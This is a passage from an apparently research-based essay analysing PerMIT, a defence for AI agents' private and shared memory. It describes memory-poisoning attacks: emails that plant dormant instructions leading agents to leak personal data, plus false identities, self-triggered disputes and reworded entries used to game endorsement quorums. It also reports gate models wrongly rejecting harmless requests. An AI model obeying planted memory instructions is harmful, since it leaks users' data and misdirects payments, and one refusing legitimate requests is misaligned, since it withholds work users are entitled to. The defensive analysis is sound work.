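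A value counts as typed even if the user only mentions it in a question. If Alice asks the assistant, "Why does Mallory's message give 40713352 as Northgate's account?", the number becomes an acceptable argument for every sensitive tool by default. An optional setting restricts typed values to particular tools. The property also covers only arguments, so a tool that releases all pending payments and takes no arguments satisfies it automatically, whatever made the agent call it.

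Reasoning Integrity concerns the agent's choices. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start with the same trusted memory, receive the same typed input and use the same random choices, while their untrusted memories differ in any way at all. Let DT(ρ) be the display transcript of a run, which records everything an attacker could have influenced that the software showed the user, along with each decision the user made. Let Beh(ρ) be the sequence of the planner model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

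DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Ordinary noninterference would require the agent to behave the same in both runs. Here the requirement applies only if the user saw the same things and made the same decisions in both, which is what "modulo the display transcript" means. For example, Mallory's note might give one account number in the first run and another in the second. If the software never shows Alice either number, the assistant behaves the same in both runs. If it shows her the number, the transcripts differ, and the theorem allows any difference in behaviour, including a payment to Mallory.

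The theorem is probably most useful in its contrapositive form. If hidden entries change what the agent does, the transcript must change too, so someone investigating a wrong payment knows that Mallory's influence passed through something on Alice's screen. This makes the influence traceable but doesn't prevent it. The theorem assumes that both runs have the same typed input, so it doesn't cover what Alice types after reading a misleading preview. It doesn't cover timing either.

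The proof checker Lean has verified both theorems for a single user, over runs of any length. The check doesn't cover the full handling of batches inside the interpreter or anything about sharing between users, which have proofs on paper. Lean also can't establish that a company's software matches the model in the proof. Jiang and colleagues found a mismatch between policy and code while testing an existing defence that is meant to block outgoing email once an agent has read anything untrusted. The code for searching emails marked the session as untrusted in one component, but the code for sending them checked another. With GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks got through, though the policy should have stopped them.

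### An approval without a purpose

PerMIT addresses three of the four questions. An approval covers an exact value (what), comes from the user (who) and applies to one tool (where), but it places no limit on when. Jiang and colleagues state that an approval isn't tied to a task, a purpose, a time or the other arguments of the call.

This matters for Alice even if Mallory has never lied to her. Suppose the company owes Mallory 200 euros for a delivery, and Alice correctly approves Mallory's account number for the payment tool. In March the assistant prepares a payment to Northgate but enters Mallory's account number, perhaps because Alice has also approved a misleading summary of supplier news for the planner model to read. The gate doesn't stop the payment because Alice has already approved that number for that tool, so Mallory gets Northgate's money even though Action Integrity holds.

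Louck's TMA-NM makes the opposite trade-off. The user's authorisation is a token that works once, for one tool, value and amount, and any change to the value cancels it. Alice's approval of the 200 euros could not authorise any payment in March. But she would have to approve each payment that relies on untrusted memory, unless two independent trusted sources confirmed the account number. Even this token doesn't record which invoice the payment is for.

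*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses the same weakness in agents generally, where each step may be allowed but the steps together produce something the user has forbidden. It recommends that an approval screen restate what the user wanted, tie the review to the exact action, state the combined consequence and make its claims checkable. For Alice, such a screen would show "Pay Northgate's invoice 118 to an account that you last used to pay Mallory", which would be much harder to approve carelessly than eight digits and a source.

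Once Alice lets the planner model read a longer text, such as a summary, the agent may also by default put parts of it into web searches and other tools the company doesn't class as sensitive, without asking her again. A stricter option requires approval for each of those tools too.

### Trojan Hippo

Jiang and colleagues tested the single-user version on *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that lie dormant in memory. In these attacks, an email plants an instruction, and the agent stores it without showing the user anything unusual. When the user brings up money, health, law, taxes or identity documents in a later session, the stored instruction leads the agent to send the user's personal information to the attacker. *Trojan Hippo Bench* uses emails whose wording was evolved automatically and has 20 test cases per set-up.

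The table gives attack success for four kinds of memory without a defence, then for PerMIT with different ways of answering the gate. No people took part in the tests.

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, list of memories in the prompt | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| No defence, Mem0 | 0% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| No defence, search over past text | 0% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
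| No defence, recent conversation in the prompt | 0% | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| PerMIT, every request accepted | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| PerMIT, the agent's own model decides | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row look less impressive given that half of the 16 undefended combinations also show 0%, including all those with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a gate that accepts everything, attack success on Kimi K2.5 still falls from 80% to 10%, so most of the protection came from keeping the text away from the planner model. Often the quarantined model had already returned a clean value or refused the attack, so the gate had nothing harmful to reject.

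With every request accepted, only two of 20 attacks succeeded on each of two models, and none succeeded on the other two. This is a good sign for the isolation, but it leaves the gate almost untested, because a verifier could reduce successes to zero by stopping about four attacks in total. Zero successes in 20 cases is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

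The results for usefulness are mixed. Jiang and colleagues measure it as the harmonic mean of scores for seven abilities, which is zero if any one score is zero. When the agent's own model answered the gate, PerMIT scored between 79 and 90. Undefended search scored between 54 and 99, and PerMIT beat it on three of the four models. The two systems search memory differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. On GPT-5.4, PerMIT scored 79, while search with a simple auditing model that discards suspicious records scored 91. No attacks succeeded against either system.

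Wrong refusals account for some of the lost performance. The agents' own models rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests at the gate, and two small Qwen models that served as verifiers rejected 8% to 32%. The larger verifier wasn't reliably better. With that verifier, Kimi K2.5's score fell to 50, compared with 90 when every decision was correct.

### Ten endorsements and a jury

The shared tier reuses these decisions. A user who has confirmed an entry may publish it with a separate approval. Other users' agents can then find the entry, but it stays untrusted for them, and each user who wants it has to confirm it at their own gate. PerMIT signs and logs each of these confirmations as an endorsement of that exact text for that tool. Once an entry has enough endorsements, it becomes "community-confirmed" for the tool, and later users' agents can normally read and use it without asking. In effect,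 each user agrees to rely on the collective judgement of the users who endorsed the entry.

Jiang and colleagues set the quorum at ten endorsements from different people, who must come from at least two groups, such as separate organisations. Only a person's first decision on a text can count towards acceptance, so Mallory can't collect two endorsements by fooling the same colleague twice. A colleague who notices the problem later can still reject the text.

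A single rejection from someone in good standing freezes the entry's promotion for every tool. It doesn't delete the entry, because then anyone could destroy good knowledge by objecting to it. The next people who want to use the entry and haven't judged it before form a panel of up to 31 members, and their ordinary decisions at the gate count as votes. Twenty acceptances clear the entry and twelve rejections remove it. A full panel always reaches one of these results, because at most 30 votes (19 acceptances and 11 rejections) can leave the entry undecided. If honest members accept good entries 90% of the time, the probability that a panel wrongly removes a good one is about 0.009%.

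A poisoned entry can get through by two routes: ten endorsements with no rejection, or a rejection followed by a panel that clears it. Let q be the probability that an honest reviewer catches the poison, N the quorum, f the number of identities the attacker controls, k the size of the panel, m the acceptances it needs, and s the number of seats the attacker can take. Then

P(promotion) ≤ (1 − q)^(N − f) + P[Bin(k − s, 1 − q) ≥ m − s],

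where Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent trials with probability p each. The first term is the chance that N − f honest reviewers all miss the poison. The second is the chance that too many honest panel members do. Jiang and colleagues use N = 10, f = 2, k = 31, m = 20, s = 1 and q = 0.6:

0.4⁸ + P[Bin(30, 0.4) ≥ 19] ≈ 0.066% + 0.830% = 0.896%.

Nearly all of the risk comes from the panel. Without a dispute, a poisoned entry passes only if all eight honest reviewers are wrong, but a panel clears it if 19 of 30 reviewers are wrong. A dispute therefore gives the entry a second, easier chance to pass, and an attacker may reject their own entry to cause a dispute.

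It also follows that asking for more endorsements hardly helps, because the panel's term doesn't contain N. Here is the bound for two quorums, with the rest of the parameters unchanged:

| Poison that each reviewer catches | Bound with 10 endorsements | Bound with 20 endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44.8% | 43.1% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 0.896% | 0.830% |
| 70% | 0.023% | 0.016% |

Doubling the quorum lowers the risk by less than a tenth in the first three rows. Raising the reviewers' accuracy from 50% to 60% lowers it more than tenfold.

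The accuracy q in the formula must hold for the least careful people attackers can reach, not just on average, because attackers can choose who sees an entry.

### Reviewers who make the same mistake

The theorem assumes that each reviewer catches the poison with probability at least q, whatever the earlier reviewers did. This doesn't require reviewers to err independently, but it is still a demanding condition, since people who share a blind spot miss the same things. In the extreme case, all reviewers react to a given entry in the same way. If each one catches 60% of poisoned entries, the group also catches 60%, and the other 40% are promoted with unanimous support. The risk is then 40%, not 0.896%. The formula still holds, but q is zero because later reviewers have no chance of catching an entry that the first one missed, so the bound is useless.

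Jiang and colleagues simulated milder correlations and found that more poisoned entries were promoted and more good ones were removed. They recommend drawing reviewers from different models and groups of users.

Mallory's note would produce this kind of shared error without any clever wording. Nobody can tell from eight digits whether Northgate has changed banks, so q is close to zero for everyone who doesn't phone to check. Ben's method of leaving out disputed invoices, from the discussion of harmless habits, is worse in one respect, because his colleagues in purchasing would be right to endorse it. Ten of them could make it community-confirmed, and Alice would then get the wrong total for the annual accounts, because an endorsement records the tool but not the purpose or the group of people for whom the entry is valid.

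### False identities and repeated attempts

The bound also depends on f, which counts every identity the attacker ever controls. If Mallory can register more accounts, fewer honest people have to be wrong for the quorum to be met. With q = 0.6 and a quorum of ten, the first term alone is 0.066% for two false identities, 1% for five and 16% for eight. If she has ten accounts spread over two groups, they meet the quorum by themselves.

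PerMIT therefore needs a service that vouches for identities and makes them hard to obtain. Employee accounts probably meet that standard, but supplier accounts may not, since Mallory could set up several small firms. The company would do better to let only staff endorse entries for payments.

The 0.896% applies to one attempt to promote one text. If Mallory rewords her note 100 times, each version is a new entry with new reviewers, and the chance that at least one gets through could be as high as 89.6%. Limits on how much each person can publish slow this down, but an honest colleague who believes the note may publish it for her, and then Mallory's limit doesn't apply. Someone who accepted one version is more likely to accept the next, which lowers q.

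Mallory can also reject entries to cause delay. Each account may freeze a given entry once per period, and repeated false objections lead to penalties. Anyone who personally confirms a frozen entry can still use it, so the harm is limited to extra work.

### Fewer approvals in a simulated community

Jiang and colleagues simulated 120 users with 122 shared entries, two of them poisoned, to measure how much work sharing saves. Reusing community-confirmed entries saved each user an average of 2.36 required approvals, or 38%, which implies a drop from about 6.2 to 3.9. This count excludes reading time and the requests that users reject.

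Raising the quorum from 3 to 14 added only 0.64 approvals per user and cut the bound by a factor of 58. This appears to conflict with the table above because the starting quorum was so weak. With a quorum of three and two false identities, one mistaken approval from an honest reviewer is enough to confirm a poisoned memory. The calculation assumes that ordinary reviewers catch 40% of poisoned memories and panel members catch 60%. The bound then falls from 60.8% to 1.05%, of which the panel accounts for 0.83 percentage points.

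The researchers also ran five billion simulated attempts to promote poisoned entries, some with attackers who adapted to what happened. For the same number of people reached, attackers who stopped showing an entry as soon as anyone rejected it succeeded 42.8 times as often as those who showed it to everyone regardless. No strategy beat the bound. But the researchers set the rates at which simulated reviewers caught poison, so the simulation tests the protocol's rules and doesn't measure how often real people or models would notice poison.

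### Ninety agents and twelve payloads

In a more realistic test, communities of up to 90 agents worked on telecom support tasks from τ²-bench and built a shared store without supervision. They extracted lessons, checked them and reviewed one another's entries. A fresh agent then attempted 24 new tasks, twice each. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the 90-agent communities.

| Model | No shared knowledge | PerMIT's confirmed entries | All shared entries, without PerMIT's filter |
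|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9 | 79.9 | 88.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 100.0 |

Sharing clearly helped two of the three models, and the third, GLM-5, had little room to improve. As the last column shows, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with all 71 entries than with the 48 the filter kept. This comparison included no attacks, so it doesn't measure how much the filter helps against them. Shared knowledge made no detectable difference on banking tasks, where agents could look up most of what they needed in the documentation.

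For the security test, the researchers submitted 12 entries containing injected instructions, and none became community-confirmed. This is encouraging, but with so few entries the attack's true success rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The entries were direct injections, which a reviewing model has a fair chance of recognising, and the test recorded only whether the community promoted them, not whether individual agents accepted them first. Nobody has yet tuned such entries against live reviewers, a gap that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker would start with that tuning, especially since each community in this test used a single family of models for every role, so wording that fools one reviewer may well fool the rest.

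In a small community of 12 agents, a disputed entry stays frozen indefinitely because the group can't produce 20 acceptances or the rejections needed for removal. Perhaps only three people at Alice's company ever pay Northgate, so Northgate's account number will never collect ten endorsements, and its safety depends on Alice alone at her gate.

### Whether people read what they approve

Action Integrity assumes that Alice means it when she accepts a value. Recent evidence suggests that people often approve things without meaning to, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in August 2026, compared with about 93% in the figures cited earlier. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove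 that users are careless.

A test with dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. According to the developer site Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's results, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

Other studies point the same way:

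- *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents. Only three said they read consent requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make the requests go away.
- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request gave too little information about what the command would do.
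- *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so it isn't evidence of growing trust.

The 0.896% from PerMIT's formula assumes that reviewers catch 60% of poisoned entries. If they caught only 13.6%, eight honest reviewers in a row would all miss the poison 31% of the time, and a panel would almost certainly clear it. The formula's bound would then exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. Judging a memory is a different task from judging a command, though. People might do better at it with a short text and its source in front of them, or worse because a false account number looks exactly like a real one.

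Replacing people with a classifier that catches 89% would lower the bound to about two in 100 million, if each reviewer still caught 89% of what the others had missed. But if every reviewer ran the same classifier and it always gave the same answer for the same text, the risk would be 11%.

Fatigue also does more damage in a shared memory than in a private one. A careless click on an ordinary permission request allows one action, but at PerMIT's gate it approves the value for every later use with that tool. If the entry is shared, the click can also count as one of the ten endorsements that switch off the gate for everyone else. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* makes a similar point about "always allow" buttons, which reduce interruptions by silently widening what the system trusts. PerMIT's approvals are narrower because each covers one value and one tool.

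Hyrax reports that the same users who approve 97% of single requests reject the agent's plans 39% of the time, so they seem to pay attention when a decision is large enough to matter. A company could therefore let Ben's verified register supply account numbers without a prompt and ask Alice to confirm only values that conflict with it. She would then see few requests, and the one about Northgate would show her both numbers and the name of the supplier who provided the new one.
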